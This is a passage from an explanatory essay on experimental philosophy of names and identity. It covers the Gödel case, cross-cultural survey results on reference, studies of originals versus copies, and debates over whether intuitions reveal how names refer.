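- Therefore *a* and *b* are the same individual.

If the participant withholds the name from *b*, the experimenter concludes that *a* and *b* are different individuals. Both inferences require the name to keep referring to one individual and never to anything else. To justify this assumption, some psychologists cite Kripke's claim that names are rigid designators, meaning that a name refers to the same thing in every possible situation.

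Dranseika and colleagues reply that even if names usually work as Kripke said, a participant may not be using the name that way. Someone who complains that Las Vegas isn't Las Vegas any more means that the city has lost its character, not that a different city has replaced it. Similarly, "no longer Jim" may only mean that Jim has changed a great deal. The opposite mistake is also possible, since a family may say that Uncle Ralph is in the urn on the mantelpiece without believing that the ashes are a person.

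The experimenter also cannot check whether participants use the name rigidly. To tell whether a participant uses "Jim" for one individual throughout, the experimenter would need to know which individuals the participant considers identical, and that is what the experiment was supposed to discover.

The rowboat experiment has this weakness because both answers say which boat "is Drifter". A participant could choose the rebuilt boat because it is more like the Drifter of thirty years ago, or the repaired one because John presumably kept calling it that. Asking about "the same boat" would not entirely solve the problem, because two people who buy the same model also have "the same boat" in a sense. It might be better to ask whether John built this boat thirty years ago, which avoids both the name and the word "same".

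Using a name to measure people's judgments about identity can change those judgments. Scientific American describes an experiment in which children saw a hamster and what seemed to be its exact duplicate. Most thought the duplicate would have the same physical traits, such as a broken tooth, but about half doubted that it would share the original's memories. That share rose to about 70% when the researchers introduced the original as "Dax". The psychologist Bruce Hood suspects that the name led children to see the hamster as more human and unique.

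### Whether a changed thing still belongs to its kind

A lemon that turns into something like an orange may no longer be a lemon, but it can still be the same piece of fruit. Whether an object is still the same kind of thing is therefore a separate question from whether it is still the same individual, although psychologists use the word "identity" for both. Identity essentialism, a component of psychological essentialism, is about what makes a thing a member of its kind.

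*Is Identity Essentialism a Fundamental Feature of Human Cognition?* (Machery, Olivola and colleagues, 2023) includes three studies with 1,723 participants in all. The first was the ten-country survey about lemons and water, in which essentialist answers varied with gender, country, education and story.

The second study compared a story about discovering what something is with a story about its transformation, and the type of story affected how people answered. In the third, the researchers kept the story the same and changed only the question. That alone changed whether people gave essentialist answers, so the researchers concluded that such judgments are "easily malleable".

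These findings are a reason for caution about the rowboat percentages, because Rose and colleagues used the same story and question in every country. A different question might have changed the size of the majorities, or even which countries stood out. The findings don't show, however, how people would judge whether a single object persists.

### Children and the copying machine

In the rowboat story, people disagree about which boat is the original. When an object is next to its duplicate, everyone can agree which is the original and still disagree about whether it matters.

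*Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (Hood and Bloom, 2008) tested this with a conjuring trick. Children aged three to six saw a scientific-looking machine that seemed to copy any object placed inside it, while an accomplice behind a screen put in a replica. The children were less willing to accept a copy of an attachment object, such as a blanket they slept with every night, than of a favourite toy. According to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, a quarter refused to let the machine copy the attachment object, and most of the others wanted the original back.

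A child might also refuse because she has more to lose if the machine damages her blanket. The second experiment avoided this problem by using an object that did not belong to the children. The researchers showed six-year-olds a metal goblet and a copy. Some children heard that the goblet was special because it was silver, and they valued the copy as highly as the original. Others heard that it had once belonged to Queen Elizabeth II, and they often valued the original more. The children apparently thought the machine could copy the silver but not the goblet's history.

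### Paintings, sculptures and furniture

*Art and authenticity* (Newman and Bloom, 2012) reports five experiments on why adults pay far more for an original painting than for a perfect copy. It considers two explanations. People may value the original as a unique creative act, or they may feel that the artist's touch has passed something on to it, a belief psychologists call contagion.

*The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork* (Jarrett, 2012) describes an experiment in which 180 participants estimated the value of two paintings of the same scene. Those who read that two artists had painted the scene by coincidence gave the paintings similar values. Those who read that one artist had copied the other valued the copy especially low and the first painting especially high. The pictures were the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from what participants believed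 about how the artists had made them.

In another experiment, 256 participants judged the value of a bronze sculpture or a piece of furniture. They valued the sculpture much more highly if they were told that the sculptor had worked on it by hand than if machines had done most of the work. The same information made far less difference for the furniture. The Yale Daily News reports a later study led by Newman in which people placed artworks between human beings and tools when judging whether something could be recreated.

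Touch may not explain the effect. *The Mind in the Object* reports studies in which the effect appeared for symbolic objects but not for functional or aesthetic ones, and neither physical contact nor creative performance could explain it. The two research programmes disagree about why an object's origin matters, but in both it matters much more for some kinds of object than for others.

### Moon rocks and a president's sweater

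*Individualism and the Extended-Self* (Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues, 2014) compared people in the United States and India, 241 in total. Each participant imagined that a machine had made an exact copy of one object, then rated the original and the copy. The ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, combined the object's price, how much the participant would like to own it and whether it belonged in a museum. The table shows how much higher the average rating was for the original than for the copy.

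| Object | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Painting by a famous artist | 37 | 13 |
| Sweater owned by John F. Kennedy | 50 | 11 |
| Dinosaur bone | 40 | 28 |
| Moon rock | 31 | 32 |

The difference between the countries was significant for the painting and the sweater but not for the bone or the rock. So Indian participants valued originals, but a connection with a particular person added less value for them.

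Some participants may not have cared about Kennedy. Gjersoe and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 609 new participants, who imagined a sweater belonging to their own favourite living celebrity. The pattern was the same, except that the Indian participants now valued the original sweater significantly more than the copy. The researchers plausibly attribute the cultural difference to American individualism, but they inferred individualism from nationality and did not measure it.

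### Attachment to history and views of names

A person's general view of names cannot explain these results, because it gives no reason to treat a silver goblet differently from a royal one, or a sculpture differently from a table. A child can use "Blanket" as the name of one particular blanket and refuse any substitute, but accept a copy of a toy that also has a name. On the causal-historical account, both names refer to the original objects, so the account doesn't explain why she accepts a copy of only one.

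Comparisons between countries support the same conclusion. Indian participants whom Machery, Olivola and de Blanc asked about Tsu Ch'ung Chih gave causal-historical answers about as often as Americans did in a later round of the experiment, yet Indians and Americans differed sharply over the celebrity's sweater. American and Chinese participants agreed about the rowboat, although these populations usually differ over the Gödel case.

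These comparisons use different samples, and country averages can hide a link between a person's answers to different questions. People who pay close attention to history might be more likely both to say that "Gödel" refers to the thief and to prefer an original painting. To test this, an experimenter would have to give the same participants a Gödel story, a persistence story and a choice between originals and copies of several kinds of object.

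## Disagreement within a population, and whether names are ambiguous

Cultural differences cannot explain why people from the same population disagree. On the original Gödel story, about 45% of Western answers and 36% of East Asian answers go against the majority in their own group, so two people from the same group are almost as likely to disagree as to agree. People answer similar stories too consistently to be guessing. But their answers also change with the wording and the setting, which would not happen if each person had a fixed theory of names.

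### Four explanations

Some people might use names causally all their lives while others use them descriptively. They would rarely notice the difference, because both uses nearly always pick out the same person. Devitt and Porter call this the Different Idiolects Theory (an idiolect is one person's version of a language). They consider it very implausible within a single community and know of nobody who defends it.

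A name might instead have two meanings for every speaker, with a description fixing its reference on some occasions and a causal chain on others. This differs from the familiar ambiguity of "Smith", a name many people share. Even a name with only one bearer would have two ways of referring, and in the Gödel story they pick out different men.

On a hybrid theory, a name has one meaning that depends on both the description and the causal chain. When the two conflict, there may be no definite answer about what the name refers to.

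Finally, the disagreement might be noise. Participants may guess, misread the story or answer a question the experimenter did not mean to ask. As Martí observes, these surveys collect initial reactions rather than considered judgments.

The explanations predict different patterns when the same person answers several questions:

| Explanation | Two similar stories | The same story in a new setting | The same question weeks later |
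|---|---|---|---|
| Stable differences | Same kind of answer | Same answer | Same answer |
| Two meanings | Same kind of answer if the settings are alike | May change from one clear answer to the other | Same answer |
| One weighted meaning | Usually the same kind of answer | Changes only if the setting alters the weights | Same answer, except in borderline cases |
| Random error | Unrelated answers | No systematic change | Often a different answer |

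Some error is systematic. Someone who always answers from the speaker's point of view will look like a stable descriptivist, whatever she thinks names refer to.

### What the 2004 scores imply

Machery and colleagues published the mean and standard deviation of each group's scores, but not how many students had each score. For the Western group we can work this out. A mean of 1.13 for 31 students implies 35 causal-historical answers in total. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the numbers of students who gave two, one and no such answers to the Gödel stories. Then:

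- a + b + c = 31
- 2a + b = 35
- standard deviation = √[(4a + b − 35²/31) / 30] = 0.88

The only whole numbers that fit are 14, 7 and 10.

For comparison, suppose that each student's two answers were unrelated, and that each answer had the same probability, p = 35/62, of being causal-historical. We would then expect about 10 of the 31 students (31p²) to give two causal-historical answers, about 15 to give one and about 6 to give none.

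No division of the 41 Chinese students exactly matches the published mean of 0.63 and standard deviation of 0.84. The nearest is 9, 8 and 24, which gives a standard deviation of 0.83. The table instead uses 9, 7 and 25, which better fits the published tests of the individual stories and of the difference between the groups. The published mean and standard deviation would fit 40 students divided into 9, 7 and 24, so they may leave out one student.

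| Causal-historical answers | Western students | Western, if answers were unrelated | Chinese students | Chinese, if answers were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 14 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| One | 7 | 15 | 7 | 17 |
| None | 10 | 6 | 25 | 20 |

Of the 31 Western students, 24 gave the same kind of answer to both stories, and 14 of those gave two causal-historical answers. Of the 41 Chinese students, 34 gave the same kind of answer to both, and 9 of those gave two causal-historical answers. If students' answers to the two stories were unrelated, 14 or more Western students would give two causal-historical answers in only about one survey in 280, and 9 or more Chinese students would do so in about one in 3,200.

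This calculation uses rounded figures from a small sample. The pilot study's result is less clear. By the same method, its 19 Western students divide into groups of 11, 5 and 3, whereas unrelated answers would give groups of about 9.6, 7.8 and 1.6.

Consistent answers to two such similar stories also don't show that students had a consistent semantics. Both stories were about a stolen discovery and ended with nearly the same question, so a student who misunderstood the question once would probably do so again. Hansen describes an experiment in which Sytsma and Livengood asked participants how they had understood the Gödel question. Those who had given the causal-historical answer tended to choose a paraphrase from the narrator's perspective, and those who had given the descriptivist answer tended to choose one from John's. They chose after answering, so some may have picked whichever paraphrase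 justified their answer. Still, students who consistently read such questions in a certain way would get the same scores as students with a stable theory of names.

The consistency also did not extend to the Jonah stories, on which the Hong Kong students averaged 1.32. A student's score can differ by at most two points between the two pairs of stories, so at least about a third of these students must have given more causal-historical answers to the Jonah stories than to the Gödel stories. A student who always used descriptive reference would not do this unless something else about the Jonah stories affected the answer, such as a reluctance to say that a speaker is talking about nobody.

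### How much of the disagreement could be error

Random guessing can't fully explain the descriptivist answers. If everyone who understood the Gödel story gave the causal-historical answer and everyone else guessed at random, half of the guessers would give the descriptivist answer. A descriptivist minority of 45% would therefore require 90% of participants to be guessing. In a class of 31, about 14 students would then give one answer of each kind, but only seven of the Western students did.

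Guessing could still explain much of the disagreement within each group. The Western scores are what we would expect if 14 students guessed at random, 10 or 11 always gave the causal-historical answer, and 6 or 7 always gave the descriptivist one. The Chinese scores fit a group in which 14 students guessed, 5 or 6 always gave the causal-historical answer, and 21 or 22 always gave the descriptivist one. Other mixtures fit too, so these figures are not estimates of how many students guessed, but they show how much guessing can go unnoticed in a group that looks consistent.

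The Gödel story could also bias answers because the original bearer of the name is a thief, and moral disapproval affects judgments that seem to have nothing to do with morality. In an experiment by Knobe, people said that a company chairman who knowingly harmed the environment for profit had done so intentionally, but did not say this of a chairman who knowingly helped it for the same reason. Readers of the Gödel story might similarly be unwilling to say that a name associated with a great discovery refers to a thief.

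Beebe and Undercoffer (2015) examined this possibility with new stories, because the 2004 stories involved wrongdoing and did not control for its influence. They concluded that moral tone had not distorted the answers in earlier research, and they again found differences both between cultures and between individuals. Li also tested the effect of moral tone and considered politeness as an explanation, but thought the evidence was too unclear to settle either question. The theft therefore probably doesn't explain why people disagree, but these results don't rule out confusion about the speaker's point of view.

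### One meaning that weighs two factors

A person who gives the description slightly more weight than the causal chain would choose Schmidt in both Gödel stories. The 2004 scores therefore fit a hybrid theory as well as they fit the view that there are two fixed groups of people. To distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter has to vary the description and the causal origin separately.

In *Concept possession, experimental semantics, and hybrid theories of reference* (2012), Genone and Lombrozo compared participants' answers to two cases about an invented disease, tyleritis. In one case only the description matched, and in the other only the causal origin did. They found no correlation between the answers. A second experiment, which specified more fully where each speaker's use of the word came from, gave the same results. They also found no reliable difference between natural kinds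 and nominal kinds, whose members share a definition rather than a hidden nature. They concluded that a mixture of "pure descriptive theorists" and "pure causal theorists" could not explain the variation in answers.

The lack of a correlation rules out a population made up entirely of these two types, but a sizeable number of people could still belong to one of them. People may also differ in how strict they are. A lenient participant says "yes" if either factor matches, and a strict one only if both do. Differences in strictness would produce a positive correlation between the two answers, while the pure types would produce a negative one, so the two effects could cancel out.

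Genone and Lombrozo thought their result might also explain the disagreements about names, since all speakers might share one hybrid theory and differ only in how they prefer to combine causal and descriptive information. Machery and colleagues had also considered variation within one person, and took it as a further reason to reject the assumption that everyone shares the same intuitions.

If the weights affect only how people answer a difficult question, speakers could share a semantics and still give different answers in surveys. But if the weights determine what a name refers to, a speaker who favours descriptions would use "Gödel" to refer to Schmidt while her neighbour uses it to refer to Gödel, even if they share a hybrid theory.

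### One word with two readings

Nichols and colleagues argued that kind terms have separate causal and descriptive readings, based on four experiments about the catoblepas, a mythical beast probably based on reports of wildebeests. In the first, participants said whether catoblepas were more like rabbits, which exist, or goblins, which don't. Reading about earlier scientists' mistakes about triceratops moved their answers towards rabbits. If people differed only in their fixed ways of using words, what they read should have made no difference.

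The other experiments compared sentences that should all be true on the causal account:

| Sentence people accepted more readily | Sentence people accepted less readily |
|---|---|
| "Catoblepas" refers to wildebeests. | Catoblepas exist. |
| Catoblepas are wildebeests. | Wildebeests are catoblepas. |
| Catoblepas are wildebeests. | Catoblepas exist. |

The difference in the last row remained when the same participants saw both sentences together. But agreement with "Catoblepas are wildebeests" was significantly above the midpoint of the scale only in the fourth experiment, which stressed the causal link to wildebeests. The earlier experiments show that people agreed with the two sentences to different degrees, but are weaker evidence that they accepted one sentence while rejecting the other.

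Nichols and colleagues explain the pattern by what each sentence presupposes. "Catoblepas are wildebeests" presupposes that catoblepas exist, so a cooperative reader adopts the causal reading, on which they do exist. "Wildebeests are catoblepas" and "Catoblepas exist" don't presuppose this, so the reader is free to adopt the descriptive reading.

Hansen mentions simpler explanations of some of the results. Participants may have thought that catoblepas were one kind of wildebeest, which would explain the second row in the same way that all dogs are animals but not all animals are dogs. They may also have taken "'catoblepas' refers to wildebeests" to mean that the myth began with wildebeests. Something similar could explain the last row. A person who says "the ghost was a curtain" does not believe in ghosts, and someone who says that catoblepas are wildebeests may only mean that what people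 took for catoblepas were wildebeests.

Devitt and Porter's experiments on the same animal, the catoblepas, are hard to reconcile with fixed differences between people. If each person used the word in only one way, the share who said it was true that catoblepas were real animals and the share who said it was true that they did not really exist should total about 100%. The total was more than 170%. A general tendency to answer "true" is unlikely to explain an excess that large.

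The order of the sentences also affected participants' answers. When "Catoblepas did not really exist" came first, 77% accepted it, compared with only 48% when it came after the sentence about real animals.

The contradictions that Devitt and Porter found when people judged the sentences one after the other mostly disappeared when another 40 people saw two similar statements together. These participants could select both statements, but only two did. Twenty-two chose only the causal-historical statement and 16 only the descriptivist one, and the group's average confidence was 8.1 out of 10. Someone aware of two meanings should be able to see that both statements can be true. However, one statement said that catoblepas "did really exist" and the other that they "did not really exist", so selecting both would have looked like a mistake even to someone who found each one plausible.

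Devitt and Porter also question whether ordinary use could give a word these two meanings. People regularly use "bank" both for the side of a river and for a place that holds money. But "There is water in the Hoover dam" is true whether a description or a causal link fixes the reference of "water", and nearly everything people say about water is like this. Nichols and colleagues accept that there may often be no fact about which reading a speaker intends, and think this is harmless. Devitt and Porter reply that it would be harmless only if it were rare.

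They are right that an ambiguous word needs two established uses, but their objection does not show that ordinary use has fixed a single meaning. The meaning may still be open, since speakers rarely need to decide. If so, the settings and sentences in these experiments could lead people to one reading or the other without revealing an existing meaning.

There is also more direct evidence against a two-sense account of words such as "water". *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023) gave 600 participants stories like Twin Earth, tested for ambiguity with three types of question, and concluded that such words are not ambiguous.

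### Li's theory of names

Li extended the idea of two readings to names in *The Referential Mechanism of Proper Names* (2023), a book based on five studies, including her experiments on perspective. In the hospital story, Emily knows Flint only as the man who built the hospital. According to Li, participants who take Emily's point of view use this description to fix the reference of "Flint", so they say she is right. Participants who rely on their own fuller knowledge fix the reference causally and say she is wrong. On this account, the descriptive and causal theories would each be correct for one way of understanding the speaker.

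Li limits her account of perspectives to Gödel-type stories, because the cultural difference has appeared only there. She thinks her results fit the view that names have two meanings better than they fit a hybrid theory, but adds that more research is needed on how the two kinds of information interact.

D'Agruma accepts that points of view explain the cultural difference, but denies that this is evidence for two kinds of reference. The causal and descriptive theories both predict that Emily's teacher will give her credit. Both may also imply that Kermit is wrong to call Flint the builder, if a descriptivist reader has by now adopted a new description of Flint, such as "the man whom the town wrongly credits".

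If readers don't adopt a new description, Kermit's statement does distinguish the theories, because a descriptivist should then call it true. But participants in both countries mostly said that Kermit was wrong. The Americans' answers provide almost no evidence of a descriptive reading, and the Chinese answers provide only a little. D'Agruma concludes that either the data cannot distinguish the theories or they support ambiguity only for the Chinese participants.

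Li replied that readers are unlikely to adopt a new description, because the stories say repeatedly that the characters know nothing else about the person named. She argued that a reasonable descriptivist would not interpret a name a speaker uses by a description the speaker doesn't have. This is a good reply about Emily, but it doesn't apply to Kermit, who knows everything the reader knows.

She also argued that the versions with the teacher and Kermit serve mainly as comparisons. The evidence about reference comes from the original version, where the theories make different predictions about whether Emily is right.

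But that holds only if people who say Emily is right mean that she is talking about Basil, the hospital's real builder. A person can say that Emily is right from her own perspective, as many of Li's Chinese participants did, and still take "Flint" to refer to Flint. The better the perspective explanation accounts for these participants' answers, the less reason there is to think that they used the name descriptively. The Italian students who called Mary's claim about Gödel true, but would still have written the thief's biography for her, seem to have done something similar.

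To support her theory, Li would need to show that participants who say Emily is right also think her statement is about Basil. An experimenter could test this by asking whether the man Emily mentioned can hear, since Basil can and Flint cannot.

Li predicts that if participants judged a sentence that no character had spoken, at least some Chinese participants would still find the answer indeterminate, and would show this in their explanations and confidence ratings. That result would count against the claim that the speaker's point of view explains all the descriptivist answers, but it would fit a hybrid theory as well as the theory that names are ambiguous.

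### An experiment to separate the explanations

In the usual Gödel story, the original bearer of the name did none of the things people credit him with. Stories in which he did some of them would be more informative. Suppose people in a town know "Tarvin" only as the name of the man who built their eight bridges. In different versions, the man whose parents named him Tarvin built none of the bridges, one, two and so on, and another man built the rest.

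Let m be the share of the bridges that the original bearer built, and w the weight that a participant gives to the description. On a simple hybrid theory, the two candidates for the name score as follows:

- original bearer: (1 − w) + w × m
- other builder: w × (1 − m)

The original bearer has the higher score when m > 1 − 1/(2w). For a pure descriptivist, w is 1, and the name refers to the original bearer if he built more than half the bridges. If w is 2/3, he needs to have built more than a quarter of them. If w is less than 1/2, the name always refers to him.

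The point at which a participant starts choosing the original bearer would therefore separate the explanations:

- If there are stable differences, some people will change their answer at about four bridges and others will always choose the original bearer, whatever the setting.
- If names have two meanings, the same person might change at four bridges when the story is about an engineering prize, but always choose the original bearer when it is about the Tarvin family's history.
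- If names have one weighted meaning, many people will change at one, two or three bridges. The setting may move this point, but should not simply switch them between the two extremes.
- If the answers are random errors, people will go back and forth as the number of bridges rises, and will answer differently when they see the same version again.

Participants would need to answer every version in both settings, and repeat the task some weeks later. They could judge a sentence that no character utters, such as "Tarvin was left-handed", so that a speaker's point of view doesn't affect their answers. Only one of the two men in the story would be left-handed. The narrator should introduce the original bearer as "a man called 'Tarvin'" and not use the name for him again. Participants might still adopt a new description from the story, so another group should write about Tarvin for townspeople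 who have heard only about the bridges.

The experiment also needs a name whose reference is undisputed. In a control story, the townspeople could introduce "the Bridgemaker" as a label for whoever built most of the bridges. Nearly everyone should change their answer at about four bridges. If they don't, the method is too unreliable to show how "Tarvin" refers.

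## Whether people's judgments are evidence of how names refer

If a well-designed experiment showed that people disagree about whom "Gödel" refers to, even when they understand the question the same way, the name might refer to different men for different speakers, or some speakers might be mistaken about a name they use competently. In *Against Arguments from Reference*, Mallon, Machery and colleagues (2009) argued that such disagreement would undermine a common kind of philosophical argument. Their critics dispute almost every step, partly because they disagree about what makes a name refer.

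### Arguments that start from a theory of reference

In these arguments, a philosopher adopts a theory of how a word refers, uses the theory to work out whether the word refers to anything, and then draws a conclusion about what exists or what people can know.

Mallon and colleagues' main example concerns beliefs. Eliminative materialists such as Paul Churchland think the sciences of the mind and brain will show that everyday psychology is badly wrong. If "belief" refers to whatever fits the everyday description, and nothing does, then there are no beliefs. William Lycan was willing to give up large parts of everyday psychology but preferred a causal-historical account of the word. On that account, "belief" refers to the states people have been talking about all along, and people were wrong about them. The two sides could agree about all the science and still disagree about whether beliefs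 exist.

Arguments about race take the same form. Some philosophers deny that races exist because nothing fits what people ordinarily believe about them. Robin Andreasen replied that on a causal-historical account, a word can refer to something that fits few of those beliefs. In ethics, Richard Boyd extended the causal-historical account to "good", which would make the nature of goodness partly an empirical question.

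### The argument step by step

Philosophers usually call people's immediate judgments about cases "intuitions". The argument of Mallon and colleagues runs roughly as follows:

1. Philosophers choose the theory of reference that best fits competent speakers' judgments about what words refer to in real and imagined cases.
2. These judgments vary between cultures and between people in the same culture.
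3. Philosophers who accept this can stop looking for a theory of reference, choose one on other grounds, or accept that words refer in different ways for different groups of people.
4. If they stop looking, they have no theory from which to argue.
5. If they choose on other grounds, they have to say what those grounds are. They can't pick a theory because it supports the conclusion they want, since the argument would then add nothing.
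6. If words refer differently for different groups, nobody can tell when two people disagree and when they are talking past each other, because nobody knows who belongs to which group. This is absurd.
7. So philosophers should give up arguments that start from a theory of reference.

Mallon and colleagues called the evidence for the second premise preliminary and argued only about what would follow if the premise were true. Later experiments have made the premise less secure. Answers to the surveys vary, but many participants seem to answer from the speaker's point of view, and the control experiments suggest that the stories may measure something other than how names refer.

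### Kripke's arguments and Kripke's judgments

In *Experimental philosophy and the theory of reference*, Deutsch (2009) denied that the survey results threaten traditional work on reference. He held that the evidence against descriptivism is that "Gödel" refers to Gödel in Kripke's story, not that anyone judges that it does, and that Kripke supported his view with arguments. Hansen quotes Deutsch as saying that facts about speakers' behaviour "are data for a psychological theory", which Deutsch distinguishes from a theory of reference.

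Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2013) reply in *If Folk Intuitions Vary, Then What?* that philosophers need a reason to believe that "Gödel" refers to Gödel in the story, and that their reason is that it seems so to them. This reason is weaker if it seems otherwise to other competent speakers. They add that Kripke called a claim's intuitive content "very heavy evidence" in its favour.

Kripke's other arguments only partly support Deutsch. Kripke objected that descriptivism makes people's mistaken belief about Peano true. Accepting this objection requires judging that the belief is false, and therefore that it is about Peano and not Dedekind. This is still a judgment about reference, though a less disputed one. Kripke also objected that the description "the man to whom people attribute the theorem" is circular. This objection doesn't depend on a judgment about a case, but it doesn't rule out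 "the man who proved the theorem", the description that picks out Schmidt.

### How much depends on the Gödel case

Devitt considers the Gödel story fanciful and gives more weight to everyday cases. Machery and colleagues set out one of these arguments using the name "Cicero":

1. Many competent speakers can't give a description that distinguishes Cicero from everyone else.
2. When they use "Cicero", the name refers to Cicero.
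3. If descriptivism were true, the name would refer to whoever fitted the distinguishing description they associate with it.
4. So descriptivism is false of "Cicero", and for the same reason it is false of many other names.

Devitt says that denying the second step would mean holding that many names, as almost everyone uses them, fail to refer to the right person. The Gödel surveys give no reason to deny that step.

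Ichikawa, Maitra and Weatherson (2012) point out in *In Defense of a Kripkean Dogma* that Kripke introduced the Gödel story only after this kind of argument. The story concerns the remaining cases, in which a speaker has a description she thinks fits just one person. Kripke accepted that descriptions fix the reference of a few names, such as "Neptune". If he was wrong about Gödel, they argue, such names are rare rather than very rare, and the causal-historical account can allow for that.

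This probably underestimates what would follow if the descriptivist answers were correct. John learns the name "Gödel" together with a single fact, and people learn many names this way in history and science lessons. If that were enough to make a name descriptive, descriptive names would not be rare.

Machery and colleagues reply to both critics that they never meant to refute Kripke's attack on descriptivism. Their target was the method of choosing theories, and refuting the simplest kind of descriptivism doesn't establish how names refer. A descriptivist could say that "Cicero" refers to whoever fits the description that experts associate with it. Ignorant speakers would then still refer to Cicero. To test this version, a philosopher needs a story in which the experts are wrong too, such as the Gödel case.

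Some real names also seem to support descriptivism. Gareth Evans noted that "Madagascar" once referred to part of the African mainland but now refers to the island. A full causal-historical theory would have to explain when a name's reference changes, and Machery and colleagues expect philosophers' judgments to differ on the cases needed to work that out.

The critics are right that the surveys don't undermine the argument about "Cicero". But as Machery and colleagues point out, this argument can't be used to choose between the causal-historical account and the more sophisticated forms of descriptivism.

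### Evidence other than judgments

In 2009 Mallon and colleagues wrote that they had "no idea" what could support a theory of reference apart from judgments about cases and the theory's philosophical consequences. Their critics have since suggested several other sources of support.

Ichikawa and colleagues compare reference with grammar. Many people would say that "Whenever someone came into Bill's shop, he greeted them with a smile" is ungrammatical, perhaps because a style guide told them so. Linguists can check records of real speech and writing to see whether English speakers use such sentences. If people in Scotland and New Jersey gave different answers about the sentence, that alone would not show that their grammars differed.

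For names, Ichikawa and colleagues propose looking at whether speakers take back what they said. Suppose a woman knows Aristotle only as "the author of *The Republic*", which Plato wrote. She finds a logical error in the book and says, "Aristotle makes a mistake in this passage." Whether she uses names descriptively or causally, she would stop saying this after learning who wrote the book. But if she uses them descriptively, she should insist that her original sentence was true, because "Aristotle" referred to the book's author, whereas if she uses them causally, she should withdraw it.

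This test would avoid one problem with the surveys. Once the speaker knows the facts, her point of view no longer differs from the narrator's, so participants have less reason to excuse her mistake. Participants would still have to distinguish what she said from what she meant, since someone who withdraws a sentence may insist that what she had in mind was true.

According to *Intuitions and the theory of reference*, theorists consider general principles of theory construction as well as fit with judgments, and they sometimes reject a judgment because of those principles. Kripke kept several claims of his theory that he found unintuitive.

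Devitt has argued for studying usage directly. Machery and colleagues call his earlier proposal a "bait-and-switch" because it relied on judgments about what other people are thinking, and making those judgments already involves deciding whom those people are thinking about. The objection is weaker against later tests in which participants wrote about a character in their own words, as Martí's criticism of the surveys had suggested. Researchers still had to interpret those answers, but participants didn't have to judge anyone's use of a name. The fifth premise is therefore much weaker than it was in 2009.

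### If names referred differently for different people

Linguists can easily accept that people disagree about grammar without saying that either side is mistaken. A commenter from the American South on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2008) gave the example of double modals (such as "might could"), many of which sound fine to Southerners and wrong to others.

Mallon and colleagues think judgments about names differ from judgments about grammar. People who disagree about grammar usually speak different dialects, but people with the same dialect and background disagree about the Gödel case. If two speakers of one dialect disagreed about a sentence in this way, linguists would start to doubt that such judgments were reliable.

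They also consider what would follow if the judgments were reliable and words referred differently for different groups. One person could truly say "Beliefs exist" while another truly said "Beliefs do not exist". This would be no more contradictory than someone in New York saying "It's noon" while someone in Paris says "It's not noon". But the people in New York and Paris know where they are, whereas nobody knows which group they belong to. There could also be many groups, because many different judgments would matter. Ten yes-or-no cases, for example, could produce 1,024 groups.

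People also can't identify their group from the theory they accept. Before Kripke, nearly all philosophers who had a view were descriptivists, yet many agreed with him as soon as they heard his examples. Mallon and colleagues think these philosophers would have given the same answers in 1931 if asked.

Ichikawa and colleagues reply by imagining a Melbourne where "Gödel" refers to the logician because of a causal chain in some parts of the city, and because he fits a description in others. A man named Kevin sees a plaque reading "Gödel lived here" but doesn't know which part he is in. He still understands the plaque, since the name refers to the same man either way. Speakers can therefore communicate without knowing how the names they use came to refer.

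They add that people associate different descriptions with the same name. If not knowing how other people's words refer made communication impossible, this would rule out descriptivism as well as reference that varies between groups. Machery and colleagues answer that different descriptions usually pick out the same person. "The loser at Waterloo" and "the winner at Austerlitz", for example, both pick out Napoleon.

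This is a good answer, but it also supports the point about Kevin. In 2009 Mallon and colleagues said their absurd conclusion extended to "discourse about anything at all". By 2013 they called this a passing remark and emphasized philosophical arguments, which often concern the cases on which theories of reference differ. The narrower claim is more plausible but also less absurd. It would be surprising, but not impossible, if some philosophers who argue about whether beliefs exist were talking past each other.

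### What makes a name refer to something

Whether people's judgments are good evidence of how names refer depends on what makes a name refer to someone. Drawing on joint work with Jussi Haukioja, Cohnitz (2015) discusses two views in *The Metaphilosophy of Language*. According to meta-internalism, a speaker's psychological states when she speaks determine which theory of reference is true of her words. According to meta-externalism, they don't, so her words could refer causally even if she and everyone around her were disposed to use them descriptively.

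A meta-internalist can accept the causal-historical account. The chain of speakers leads from "Gödel" to the man who took the manuscript, but it determines reference only because speakers are disposed to use the name for whoever is at the other end.

Cohnitz prefers meta-internalism because a theory of reference should help to explain how people communicate. Imagine a community in which everyone uses and understands "Gödel" as a name for whoever proved the theorem. If the name nevertheless referred to the thief, its reference would play no part in explaining how they understand one another. Cohnitz calls such facts "semantic secrets" and sees no point in a theory that allows them. In simplified form, Cohnitz and Haukioja's definition says that a name N refers to an object O in a language when:

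- a relation R connects N to O, and
- competent speakers of the language are disposed to treat objects like O as the referents of expressions like N when they believe that R connects them.

The definition works well when speakers agree. But if 55% of speakers followed the causal chain and 45% followed the description, it's unclear whether either relation would meet the second condition, and "Gödel" might refer to nobody in the story. If meta-internalism were applied to each speaker separately, the name would instead have a different referent for each group. Cohnitz's argument from communication doesn't support one result over the other, because people would communicate well within each group but not always between them.

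Even on meta-internalism, a survey answer is not a disposition. Cohnitz thinks that when a participant says whom "Gödel" refers to, she may be reporting how she understood John's sentence, much as people report what they have seen. Or she may be giving an opinion about how names work, as Devitt and Martí suppose. Only a report of how she understood the sentence is good evidence of how she uses names.

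To tell them apart, Cohnitz suggested comparing people's answers with their eye movements, which theorizing can't easily influence. In an experiment by Keysar, Lin and Barr, a participant hid a roll of tape in a bag. A partner who didn't know about it then asked the participant to move "the tape", meaning a cassette that both could see. Participants often looked towards the hidden roll before the cassette. Cohnitz infers that early eye movements may follow semantic reference and later ones speaker's reference, but notes that this still needs testing.

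The 2025 eye-tracking study of names found that participants' eye movements conflicted with their true-or-false answers. If eye movements show how people understand a name, many of those answers poorly reflected that understanding.

Cohnitz says Devitt seems to be a meta-externalist and traces this to Devitt's interest in how people get information about the world from language. Cohnitz accepts that a theory meant to explain this, rather than communication, might need different methods. On such a view, people can be good or bad at making judgments about names, just as they can be with judgments about physics.

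Jackman (2009), in *Semantic intuitions, conceptual analysis, and cross-cultural variation*, gives judgments a larger role. He compares them with moral judgments, which people may revise to make them consistent. On this view, the facts about reference are whatever results from the best way of making speakers' judgments fit together. A judgment can be wrong if it conflicts with others the speaker holds more firmly, but speakers' judgments can't all be wrong, because they help determine the facts.

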